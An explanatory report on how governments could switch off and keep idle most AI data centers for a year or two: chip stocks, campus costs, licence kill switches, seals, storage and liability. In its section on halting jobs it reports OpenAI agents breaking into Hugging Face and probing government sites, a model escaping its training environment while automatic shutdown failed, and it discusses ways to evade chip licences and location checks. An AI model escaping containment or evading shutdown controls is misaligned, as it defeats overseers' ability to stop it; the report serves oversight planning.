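# Idling the world's AI data centers for a year or two: how it would be done and what it would cost

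## What would it mean to idle most of the world's AI data centers?

An AI data center is a building or campus full of processors made for the arithmetic behind AI models. Idling one means keeping its hardware from normal work for a limited time, with the intention of using it again. Some people who fear that AI is advancing faster than anyone can control it want governments to be able to idle most of the world's AI data centers at once, for a year or two. No government has tried this. Whether it could work depends partly on engineering and partly on money, because the chips, the loans that paid for them and the electricity contracts would all keep costing money while the machines were off.

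### Inside an AI data center

The processors are AI accelerators, or AI chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. One accelerator is far too small for a leading model, so builders connect thousands of them through a very fast network to form a cluster that can work on a single job. That job may be training, which makes or changes a model, or inference, which runs a finished model to answer a user's question. The same chips can usually do both, so any rule that forbids training but allows inference has to account for operators using software to switch chips between the two.

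Most of the other equipment powers or cools the accelerators. A substation and transformers lower the grid's high voltage to what the racks can use, and batteries and generators cover interruptions. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat. In the newest designs, liquid carries that heat from the chips to cooling equipment outside.

Many AI accelerators belong to one company and are used by another. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft own large fleets of them, and all but Meta have long rented out much of theirs. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave mainly rent out accelerators, which they usually buy with borrowed money. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of the computing power they use. At a site in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe developed the buildings, Oracle leased them and OpenAI uses the computing power. An order to shut one campus can therefore affect a landlord, a chip owner,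 a tenant, a power supplier and several sets of lenders, each with a different contract.

### Buterin's soft pause

In *d/acc* (January 2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, asked what regulation he would support if the risk from AI were high and the dangerous systems were perhaps five years away. His first choice was legal liability. If he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular", he would support a soft pause, meaning the capability to cut worldwide computing power by about 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment. The time would be used for preparation, and he thought a year of emergency effort could be worth many years of complacent work.

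He limited the scheme to industrial hardware, which excludes laptops and phones. Because the target is below 100 percent, nobody would have to put spy chips in consumer devices or force small countries to comply. As ways to carry it out, he pointed to existing proposals for registering hardware, in which a data center's owner declares its location and chips to a public authority, and for verifying where the hardware is. He also pointed to a more ambitious design in which chips stop working unless international bodies sign a permission every week. He preferred a technical switch to a legal order because legal orders invite exemptions, above all for armed forces, and a switch that works on every device or none leaves less room for them.

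Buterin called all this a temporary stopgap, since what takes a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop in about five years. He also argued that, until the critical moment, merely having the capability "would cause little harm to developers", but his essay doesn't estimate what using it would cost. Even the claim about having it seems safest while everyone thinks a pause is unlikely, because a bank lending against accelerators would want to know the odds that somebody turns them off, and would care more as those odds rose.

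Buterin's later statements differ slightly from one another. *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* (Basu, 2026) reports that when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to data-center building, Buterin replied on X that the ability to cut computing power by 90 to 99 percent would be the better policy. *Crypto Bubble Check* (Francis, 2026) reports that by 9 November 2026 he backed slowing the data-center race itself, which sounds closer to Sanders's position.

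Later that month, Buterin (2026) wrote about who gets to lead in AI development. His *Contra Scott on SURA* answered the blogger Scott Alexander, who had defended a strategy called Plan C. Under Plan C, the safety-minded companies race ahead, agree among themselves to pause when AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, and use their lead to make one system safe. Buterin wrote that he felt "very uncomfortable" with this, and compared it to openly nationalistic calls for the same race. He claimed only "medium confidence" in any of his views on the subject.

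The objection is fairly consistent with the soft pause. In 2025 Buterin had already rejected the idea that one side should win the race and then dictate limits to the other, and said that any limits should fall on everyone equally. His pause would cover everybody's industrial chips, whereas Plan C's binds a few leading companies. He has also suggested splitting a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, across several jurisdictions so that no single organization holds them all, as EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reported. Like a switch with several keys, this would divide control. His support for openly published models, which EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) described alongside his call for cross-border oversight, is harder to reconcile with a pause, because anyone who has downloaded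 such a model can keep running it on hardware the pause doesn't cover.

### The stock of chips, and a reference campus

The size of a 90 percent cut depends on the world's total stock of AI chips. These chips differ widely in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, put the world's stock at a little over 15 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025, growing about 3.3-fold a year. One more year at that rate gives roughly 50 million at the end of 2026, though this extrapolation could easily be off by a third.

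Even if the total is wrong, the growth rate can be used to estimate how far back a cut would take the world. At 3.3-fold a year, the stock of computing power grows tenfold in just under two years, so a 90 percent cut would return it to about its level at the end of 2024. A 99 percent cut would return it to its level in early 2023. But researchers would keep everything they had learned since then about getting more out of each chip.

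Costs are easier to think about for a single site. The reference campus is a hypothetical AI data center that draws one gigawatt at full load, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The figures below are rounded assumptions based on hardware specifications, prices and contracts from 2025.

| Reference campus | Figure | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 500,000 | 2 kilowatts each, including cooling and other overheads |
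| Computing capacity | 1.25 million H100-equivalents | 2.5 per accelerator |
| Construction cost | $50 billion | Low end of Nvidia's range |
| of which chips, with servers and network | $35 billion | Nvidia's estimate of its own share |
| of which everything else | $15 billion | Remainder: building, power, cooling |
| Yearly revenue | $12 billion | Rounded down from a large 2025 contract |
| Yearly running cost | $1 billion | $0.6 billion electricity, $0.4 billion other |

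The estimated number of accelerators assumes Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which fits 72 of them in a rack drawing around 120 kilowatts. Adding a fifth for cooling, storage and losses gives 2 kilowatts per accelerator. A campus filled with newer chips would hold a different number and do more work per watt.

The construction cost comes from an interested party, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, who told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. That autumn the brokerage Bernstein estimated the total at closer to $35 billion, so $50 billion may be too high. The chip share is close to another estimate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) prices 16 H100s at about $500,000, or $31,000 each, compared with $28,000 per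 H100-equivalent at the reference campus.

Revenue here means what the owner earns by renting out computing power, not what a tenant such as OpenAI then earns from its own customers. Press reports in 2025 described a contract under which OpenAI would pay Oracle $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 gigawatts, or about $13 billion per gigawatt per year. At $12 billion a year, the reference campus earns about $2.70 per accelerator for every hour of the year. The electricity figure assumes 8 terawatt-hours a year at $75 per megawatt-hour. The $400 million for staff, repairs, insurance and local taxes is the least certain figure in the table. Running cost excludes depreciation and interest.

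The gap between the last two rows matters most for a pause. Switching the campus off for a year would lose $12 billion of revenue and save at most $1 billion in running costs, leaving the owner of this $50 billion campus about $11 billion worse off.

The world's 50 million H100-equivalents amount to 40 reference campuses of 1.25 million each, or 40 gigawatts. Older chips need more electricity for the same work, so the world's AI data centers probably need somewhat more power, perhaps 40 to 50 gigawatts. A 90 percent soft pause would idle the equivalent of 36 reference campuses.

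### Four measures that people call a pause

Politicians and campaigners use the word "pause" for at least four measures, and these do very different things to a campus like this one.

A ban on new construction would leave every existing chip running, and the chips' owners might gain, since scarce capacity rents for more. This is the version with political force in the United States. In November 2026 Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia on promises to pause or slow data-center building, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on the elections (Parekh 2026). The investment bank Evercore estimates that those states hold more than 40 percent of planned American capacity. More than a dozen Ohio towns also voted for halts or restrictions. Parekh still expects the buildout to continue, but with more obstacles.

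A cap on training leaves the chips switched on but limits what they may do. The most detailed version is a draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^24 arithmetic operations, and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Existing models would stay in use. The halt could last for decades, far longer than Buterin's one or two years. It also has to be worldwide, because Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

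The upper limit of 10^24 operations is low. Training the open model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many. The reference campus, running a single job at 40 percent of its theoretical speed, would pass the limit in a little over half an hour. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft would allow outside monitored sites, would need about five years. So a training cap on a working campus depends on somebody monitoring, more or less continuously, what the chips do, whereas an inspector can check a campus that has been shut down by looking at its power meter.

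The bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026 also regulates what developers do. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that it would permanently prohibit superintelligence, defined as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy such systems. Penalties run up to 20 years in prison. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers, but the sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January 2027. None of the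 provisions he reported would require shutting down chips that run approved models.

A halt in chip production stops the stock of chips from growing, but owners can keep running their existing chips until they wear out. The MIRI draft would let production continue but track new chips from the factory so that none escape monitoring. Idling data centers without halting production means that new accelerators pile up unused and all become available when the pause ends, which researchers call a hardware overhang.

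Idling existing chips is the only one of the four that takes away the campus's revenue, and among these proposals only Buterin's would do it to most of the world's stock. The newest proposals instead try to keep the machines busy. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to disclose how they use their computing power, have an auditor verify the disclosures, and shift most of that power from research on more capable models to serving customers and safety work. They estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. That is the low end of the delay Buterin wanted, and if the estimate is right, it would cost chip owners much less. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too little, and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

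Even the milder measures have powerful opponents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November 2026 that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China. Both were discussing research and development, not shutting down the services that customers already pay for.

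A soft pause would affect those services. In Larsen and Dean's example disclosure for one company, capabilities research uses 64 percent of the computing power, serving customers uses 19 percent, and the safeguards that screen customers' requests use 4 percent. If that company lost 90 percent of its computing power and stopped all research the same day, the remaining 10 percent would cover less than half of what its customers and safeguards now use. After a 99 percent cut, the remaining computing power would cover about a twentieth.

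## How could AI chips be switched off at scale?

An authority could make such a cut at the level of the jobs, the chips, the servers or the whole site's electricity supply. The more physical methods are mostly easier for an outsider to check, but they also tend to stop more work that nobody meant to stop.

| Method | Time to take effect | Who has to act | What else stops | What an outsider can check |
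|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to stop jobs | Seconds to hours | The operator's staff | Nothing beyond the named jobs | Mainly the operator's own records |
| Expiring licence in the chip | Up to a week | Whoever issues the licence, by withholding it | All work on licensed chips | Whether sample chips stop without a licence |
| Disconnecting selected servers | Minutes remotely, a day or so by hand | Staff at the site | Other work on the same servers | Open breakers, meters on each row |
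| Disconnecting the whole site | Seconds in an emergency, hours if orderly | The utility, and whoever controls backup power | Storage, networks, unrelated customers | The site's power meter, heat seen from satellites |

The one-week figure comes from Buterin's design. The other times are estimates based on how data centers normally operate.

### Ordering operators to stop jobs

Every large cluster runs scheduling software that assigns work to chips and can cancel it. Engineers save a training run's progress at regular intervals, so cancelling the run normally loses a few hours of work at most. OpenAI cancelled its own jobs this way twice in 2026.

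In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company immediately paused inference with its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts) on the latest models it meant to release. Smaller training runs continued, but the largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. Under new rules described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), monitoring tools should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it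 is a false alarm.

The next incident showed that a halt order can fail. On 20 September an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a human acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown didn't work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. About five days later, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge.

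OpenAI has since built a central halt system, Control Room, for its research clusters. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that a job stops producing output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt it. Each time a job requests more output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission. The delay arises because the software keeps a temporary copy of recent permissions, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the system works again.

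None of this required OpenAI to switch off a chip. The accelerators stayed available for whatever work the company still allowed, which makes stopping jobs much cheaper than idling a data center but would also make it hard for an outsider to confirm that the jobs had stopped. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought it would probably be difficult to tell what kind of work chips are doing from outside measurements such as power use if a well-funded government were trying to hide it.

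A worldwide order would also have to reach many operators who don't want to obey, and a company that rents out chips often can't see what its customers run on them. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, written for MIRI, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded the technological readiness of methods like these. They gave software that monitors or restricts jobs a low grade, meaning that it has no working prototype and important aspects of it are still undefined. They also warned that it may be easier to get around than other methods. Control Room does work, but it is run by the same company it restrains.

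### A licence that expires

Chips could instead stop automatically unless someone renewed their permission to run. In the design Buterin sketched in *d/acc*, manufacturers build a small, trusted security chip into all industrial AI hardware. Three major international bodies, at least one without military ties, each hold a secret key. Every week, each body uses its key to publish a new digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the key's holder can produce. Operators pass the three signatures to their hardware, and the security chip checks them and lets the hardware run for another week. If even one body withholds its signature, all the hardware stops when the current week ends.

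The signatures don't name any device, so one set keeps every accelerator running. Buterin suggested that the chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, which would stop the three bodies from secretly passing them to a friendly army. But because the signatures work on every device, the bodies also can't spare a hospital's diagnostic service or choose between a 90 percent cut and a 99 percent cut. If the signatures lapse, every licensed chip stops. Only hardware without a working licence module keeps running, such as older chips, consumer hardware and machines whose owners have disabled the module.

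Requiring all three signatures makes it hard to keep chips running without permission, but a single missed signature could stop them by accident. If each body independently failed to sign on time in one week out of a thousand, the chance of an accidental worldwide stop would be about 14 percent a year. A grace period would reduce that risk, but it would delay a deliberate stop by the same amount of time, and a week is already slow for an emergency.

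Buterin would check compliance by random inspection. An inspector could withhold the signatures from a sample of chips and see whether they stopped. If owners had disabled the modules on 1 percent of chips, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those chips.

A licence could also name individual chips, so a government could keep some sites running. That would bring back the pressure for exemptions that Buterin wanted to avoid. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licensing in its plan for a "Compute Pause Button", along with hardware that could shut down large clusters remotely or automatically once they exceed a limit. Not all of the hardware changes are ready to deploy, according to the paper.

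Nvidia opposes building kill switches into chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch would be a permanent weakness for hackers and hostile governments to exploit, and that it would damage trust in American technology. He rejected the comparison with remotely wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses and controls that feature.

An expiring licence avoids part of the security problem. The operator fetches the signatures, so nobody needs outside access to the chip, and a thief who stole all three keys could use them only to keep chips running. To stop the chips, an attacker would have to prevent one of the three bodies from signing, which may not be very hard. Lack of trust is a harder problem to solve. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, and customers who fear a foreign switch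 will look for chips without one. Buterin wanted limits to apply equally to everyone, which would remove the advantage of buying elsewhere, but only if Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers also fitted the module.

### How long it would take to license most chips

No accelerator on the market carries Buterin's licence. If manufacturers fitted it only to new chips, the share of capacity without it after *n* years would be 1/*g*ⁿ, where *g* is the factor by which the total stock grows each year. The table gives the share with the licence for a stock that doubles every year and for one that grows 3.3-fold, the rate Epoch AI measured. It assumes that no old chips retire, and retirements would raise the shares somewhat.

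| Years after fitting begins | Stock doubles yearly | Stock grows 3.3-fold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 75% | 91% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 97% |
| 4 | 93.75% | 99% |

These percentages make the scheme look stronger than it is, because the stock of unlicensed chips doesn't shrink as the licensed stock grows. When the licences lapsed, the world would return to the computing power it had when manufacturers began making licensed chips.

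Engineers would also have to design the module first. Barnett and colleagues gave a low readiness grade to hardware-enabled mechanisms, the class that includes the module. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about one version of a FlexHEG, a secure processor that works alongside an AI chip and can control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. The processor might sit in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They thought engineers could probably design and test this version in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips, although they expected most of the methods in their report to need years of research.

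If the work began in January 2027 and all new chips carried the module from January 2029, licences would cover 90 percent of capacity by spring 2032 with the stock doubling every year, or by about the end of 2030 with it growing 3.3-fold a year. By January 2029, the chips already made would amount to between 200 million and 540 million H100-equivalents, or 4 to 11 times the world's stock at the end of 2026. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a forecast that leading laboratories could cross dangerous thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028, which would be too early for a module fitted only to new chips to help.

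Retrofitting would help a great deal if owners allowed it. If each accelerator took an hour, 250 technicians could retrofit the reference campus in a year, and about 10,000 could retrofit the world's stock in the same time. The hour is a guess, and the work could easily take longer for liquid-cooled chips in a crowded rack. Even so, the labour looks affordable next to a $50 billion campus. Persuading owners to accept a device that might destroy their chips could be harder than installing it.

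The closest feature to an off switch that has reached working hardware can locate a chip but can't stop it. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge being sent, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. Barnett and colleagues gave on-chip location tracking a low grade in 2025, but *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that engineers have since demonstrated this method on Nvidia H100s. According to Scher and Thiergart, its main weakness is that anyone who extracts the chip's key can fake its location. Nvidia announced its own location software in December 2025, which customers can choose to install.

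Congress may require location checks on exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act would give manufacturers 180 days to add location verification to the chips it covers before exporting them, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The Commerce Department would also have a year to assess further mechanisms, including tamper protection, and could require them within two years after that. In July 2026 the Act was due to be added to the Senate's annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The Washington Sun reported that Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls for that bill on 3 December. The location rule would apply only to exports, so it would not cover chips installed in American data centers.

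### Disconnecting servers and whole sites

The methods available now for switching off chips already in place depend on people at the site. The MIRI draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also starts with people on site, giving inspectors continuous physical access while engineers develop tamper-resistant mechanisms for later use.

Most servers contain a small management computer that can turn off the rest of the machine on command, over a separate network from the one that carries the AI work. Staff can also open the breakers that feed each rack. The reference campus has about 7,000 racks, so at five minutes a rack, 20 people would need around 30 hours to open and lock all the breakers. Storage, cooling pumps, fire detection and ordinary cloud servers could stay on if staff know which racks do what. An inspector can see that a breaker is open, but would need seals or repeated visits to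 ensure it stays open.

Barnett and colleagues gave controls at the level of the data center a high readiness grade, meaning that there is no technological hurdle. Their category includes kill switches for chips, limits on the connections between chips, and classifying work from outside measurements, which Scher and Thiergart thought difficult. The grade is much more plausible for switching chips off than for classifying their work.

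If the utility only disconnects a campus from the grid, batteries take over at once and diesel generators start within about a minute, often with enough fuel for a day or two. Some campuses also have their own gas turbines. Shutting down the whole campus therefore also requires isolating the batteries and disabling every generator. Police or soldiers could do this with a few electrical engineers, even if the operator refused to help.

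Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off button near the exit, which cuts electricity to the equipment and its cooling so that firefighters can enter safely. It works in seconds, but it usually covers only one room, and a sudden cut can corrupt data and damage hardware. In an orderly shutdown, staff would save the work, turn off the servers, keep coolant moving until the chips had cooled, and then cut power at the main breakers. That would probably take hours. Authorities closing many campuses would stagger the shutdowns to protect the grid.

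Everything on the site would lose power, which on a mixed cloud campus might include servers for hospital records and payment systems. But a foreign government could confirm the shutdown without knowing anything about the software. Even without access to the power meter, it could use infrared satellite images to check that the cooling equipment had stopped giving off heat.

Barnett and colleagues think it would be relatively straightforward, technically, to shut down an AI system that exists only in data centers. If the system has spread to personal computers, they think even finding those computers could be effectively impossible, and they are unsure whether any shutdown would work. Their ideas for further research include turning off parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area.

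## Should idle chips be sealed where they stand or taken into storage?

Switching off the reference campus takes hours, but keeping it off for a year or two is harder because its owner would lose about $11 billion a year and its government might be tempted to restart it. The authorities could seal the racks or their power supply and leave everything in place. Alternatively, they could move the accelerators to bonded storage, where goods stay privately owned but cannot leave without official release, or destroy the chips under supervision.

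Sealing chips in place looks clearly better for a large campus when the pause has a planned end, as long as the seals raise an alarm when somebody opens them. Storage suits small clusters, which are hard to watch one by one. Destruction makes sense mainly for chips that no longer work.

### How nuclear inspectors use seals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has decades of experience with this kind of custody. A country first declares its nuclear material and describes its facilities. Inspectors then compare the declaration with the site's records and their own counts and measurements. They also check that each building matches its declared design, and they install cameras and seals, as a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) explains.

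The seals and cameras cover the time between visits. The simplest seal is no larger than a coin and doesn't lock anything or send a signal. An inspector puts it on a container or the hatch to a room and can return years later to see whether anyone has opened it, according to Wagman's *Field verifiable passive seals*. Inspectors used to send these seals back to headquarters to be examined, but they can check a newer type on the spot, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The agency also uses electronic seals and collects data remotely from unattended cameras and sensors. Its electronic seals, cameras and measuring systems worked more than 99.9 percent of the time.

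The agency does all this with a small staff. The IAEA says a core group of about 275 inspectors does the regular field work. In 2023 the agency verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 cameras and carried out 3,136 field verifications, which took 14,302 days, or about four and a half days each. All of its safeguards equipment, some 55,600 items, cost €259 million, less than 1 percent of the price of one reference campus. Trained inspectors would be harder to find quickly than equipment. New inspectors take a six-month course, and only 11 finished it in the year to June 2025.

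Chips are in some ways harder to verify than uranium, because an unpowered chip emits no radiation by which a detector could identify it. Inspectors would have to record serial numbers before the shutdown, and might later need to power up a random sample to confirm that the chips were genuine. But a secret restart of a large part of a campus would show up on its power meter.

A government can also shut inspectors out. North Korea expelled them in 2009 and restarted work on uranium and plutonium within a few years, according to Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities*. Once somebody breaks the seals or removes the cameras, inspectors lose continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of where everything has been. War can have the same effect. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that it had stopped all field verification in Iran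 in February because of the fighting, and had since carried out one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant.

### The custody rules in the MIRI draft

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues applies similar rules to chips. It requires any group of connected or neighbouring chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity to be in a facility that the government has declared to an international technical body. One rack at the reference campus holds 180 H100-equivalents, about 11 times that threshold.

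Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register of them. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them, and governments would have to update it at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips, even within one country, would need the technical body's approval and would have to give at least 14 days' notice so that inspectors could watch. The body could also demand chain-of-custody records, which show who held the chips at each stage of a move.

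Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the technical body certifies that they have been destroyed. Otherwise an owner could report chips as scrap and keep them. Nobody may salvage or resell parts without permission.

Large data centers would stay where they are, under private ownership. Smaller clusters may have to move into larger data centers, but their owners could keep using them remotely. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate the large sites within days or weeks, but that moving the small clusters could take longer because the receiving sites might need more capacity. As a compromise, they suggest that governments bring sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents under control in the first 10 days and sites above 10,000 in the next 30. Barnett and colleagues rated the readiness of data center inspections and continuous monitoring as high, but that of consolidation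 as only medium, meaning it would take significant effort.

A soft pause could be simpler because its small clusters would be off, so they could go to an ordinary secure warehouse instead of waiting for space in a data center. A 90 percent cut could probably exempt many of these clusters, but a 99 percent cut would allow far fewer exceptions.

### What it would take to empty the reference campus

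A full Blackwell rack weighs about 3,000 pounds (1.36 tonnes), according to Nvidia, so the campus's 7,000 racks weigh about 9,500 tonnes. Before moving a rack, workers would have to drain its coolant, disconnect its hoses and its power and network cables, label everything, and pack the rack upright in a shock-absorbing crate. Owners who had thrown away the original crates would need thousands of new ones.

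The estimates below assume 16 hours of labour per rack, 12 crated racks per truck, and 4 square metres of floor per rack including aisles. For sealing, they assume two people need five minutes per seal. The lower sealing estimates are for sealing the power supply to each row, with ten racks and two power feeds per row. The higher ones are for sealing the front and back of every rack.

| Reference campus | Sealing in place | Bonded storage | Destruction |
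|---|---|---|---|
| What staff handle | 1,400 to 14,000 seals | 7,000 racks | 125,000 trays of four accelerators |
| Labour | 30 to 300 person-days | 14,000 person-days each way | 10,000 person-days, plus shredding |
| Time | 3 days with 10 people, or 15 with 20 | 70 working days with 200 people | 50 working days with 200 people, plus shredding |
| Transport and space | None | 600 truckloads, 28,000 square metres | Depends on where the shredding happens |
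| Hardware lost | Little from handling | $350 million if 1 percent breaks | Up to $35 billion |
| Later inspection | Frequent, at every campus | Easier, since campuses can share a warehouse | None after certification |
| Restart | No reinstallation | At least 14 weeks of reinstallation | Owner must buy new chips |

The labour figures are rough guesses, and a difficult site could easily need twice as much. Even so, moving the racks would be cheap compared with what they are worth. At $100 an hour, labour would cost $11 million each way, and crates and trucks might add $15 million or $20 million the first time. Damage is a much bigger worry. The campus's hardware cost about $70,000 per accelerator, so breaking one in a hundred would cost many times more than the move. Static discharge can ruin a chip, and damp storage can corrode one.

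Taking out only the trays that hold the accelerators would reduce the weight but wouldn't save much work. If two people needed 20 minutes to remove and pack each tray, the job would still take about 10,000 person-days.

Emptying 36 reference campuses at once would take more than 20,000 truckloads, a million square metres of warehouse space and 7,200 workers for 14 weeks. It would be hard to find enough people who know how to dismantle liquid-cooled racks, though trucks and warehouses are easy to find on that scale. The real total would be higher, because much of the world's stock is older machines. Nvidia's server with eight H100s, at about 130 kilograms, weighs more than twice as much per unit of computing capacity as the Blackwell rack.

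Sealing every rack on the reference campus would take 14,000 seals, more than half the number the IAEA verified worldwide in 2023. Sealing every rack on 36 campuses would take about 19 times the IAEA's number. Sealing the power supply to each row instead would reduce the total to about twice the IAEA's number, but it wouldn't stop anyone from carrying chips out of the building. Inspectors would also need cameras at the exits and a count of the chips. Scher and Thiergart thought inspectors could start using both immediately if governments let them in.

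The IAEA has a similar problem with stores of spent nuclear fuel. As an alternative to sealing every cask, it has installed laser curtains at five facilities in four countries to detect anyone entering a defined area. The same method seems well suited to a data hall that has a few doors and that people need to enter only for maintenance.

Keeping two inspectors on duty around the clock takes about ten people per site. The 36 campuses would need about 360 inspectors, more than the IAEA's core group, but the same chips are actually spread over many more sites. If there were 500, the same coverage would take about 5,000 people, so most sites would have to rely on remote cameras, electronic seals and surprise visits. Moving the contents of the smallest sites into shared warehouses would save the most inspectors per truckload.

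### How quickly could someone break out?

Inspectors have to detect a breach before the person responsible gains much from it. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of fresh highly enriched uranium within a month, because a country could turn it into bomb components in a matter of weeks. Monthly visits would be far too slow for a sealed campus. If its staff had maintained the equipment, they could cut the seals, close the breakers and start the cooling, and the first racks might run within a day. Electronic seals could raise an alarm within minutes, and the MIRI draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared site within 12 hours from an international airport. If the government behind the breach turned them away, other countries would know about it but would still have to decide what to do.

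How much harm an early restart could do depends on what the pause is for. Secretly running 1 percent of the campus's racks would barely change the cut in world computing power. But those 70 racks could exceed the MIRI draft's limit for a single training run in under two and a half days, assuming they reached 40 percent of their theoretical speed. One rack would need about five and a half months. Seals that are good enough for Buterin's pause could therefore not be enough to enforce a strict ban on training.

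Moving the chips into storage would delay a restart longer than sealing them in place, but perhaps by less than it seems. The 200 workers who took 14 weeks to empty the campus would need at least as long to refill it. But a government in a hurry could send 2,000 workers and might finish in a few weeks, if the loading docks could handle the traffic, and it could start using the first racks long before the job was done. Storing the chips abroad would delay a restart much more, though few governments would agree to that.

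Leaving the accelerators in place and storing only the racks' power supplies would be a cheaper compromise. Power supplies are less valuable and easier to handle than accelerators, but they are also easier to replace, so this would hold back a private owner better than a government that had prepared for a breakout.

### Destroying the chips

Arms-control treaties have often relied on destruction. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required its members to scrap dozens of large warships, and countries have verifiably destroyed most of the 97 chemical weapons factories declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention, as Scher and colleagues note. Those countries were giving up weapons for good, whereas the owner of an idle campus expects to rent out its chips again.

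Destroying the chips also wouldn't keep computing power down for long unless chip production stopped too. The world's stock grew by about 35 million H100-equivalents in 2026. At that pace, factories could replace the 45 million lost in a 90 percent cut in about 15 months. Computing power would then recover within the one or two years that Buterin wants the cut to last, and the owners would have lost up to $35 billion of hardware per campus for nothing. A country that couldn't make or buy new chips would take much longer to recover, so destruction might be useful against a government that had already broken an agreement.

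### Who bears the loss if chips are damaged or go missing?

American customs law offers a partial model for bonded storage. Customs warehouses hold imported goods with duty unpaid, normally for up to five years. Most installed chips have already cleared customs, so a pause law would have to create a similar status for them.

Goods in a customs warehouse are stored at their owner's risk and expense. The warehouse company posts a bond, and if goods disappear or leave without permission, the company or its insurer must pay the government damages that can equal the value of the goods. The owner gets none of that money. The owner can sue the warehouse under ordinary storage law, but generally has to show that it failed to take reasonable care, and the storage contract may limit the payment. Owners would therefore want their own insurance, which could be hard to find for $35 billion of chips in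 one building.

Suing the government could be even harder. Federal law bars many claims over goods that customs officers detain. In *Kosak v. United States* (1984), the Supreme Court applied that rule to a man who said customs had damaged his art collection while holding it. Unless a pause law said otherwise, an owner whose chips came back broken might get nothing from the government. Whether the government must pay for taking custody of the chips is a separate issue.

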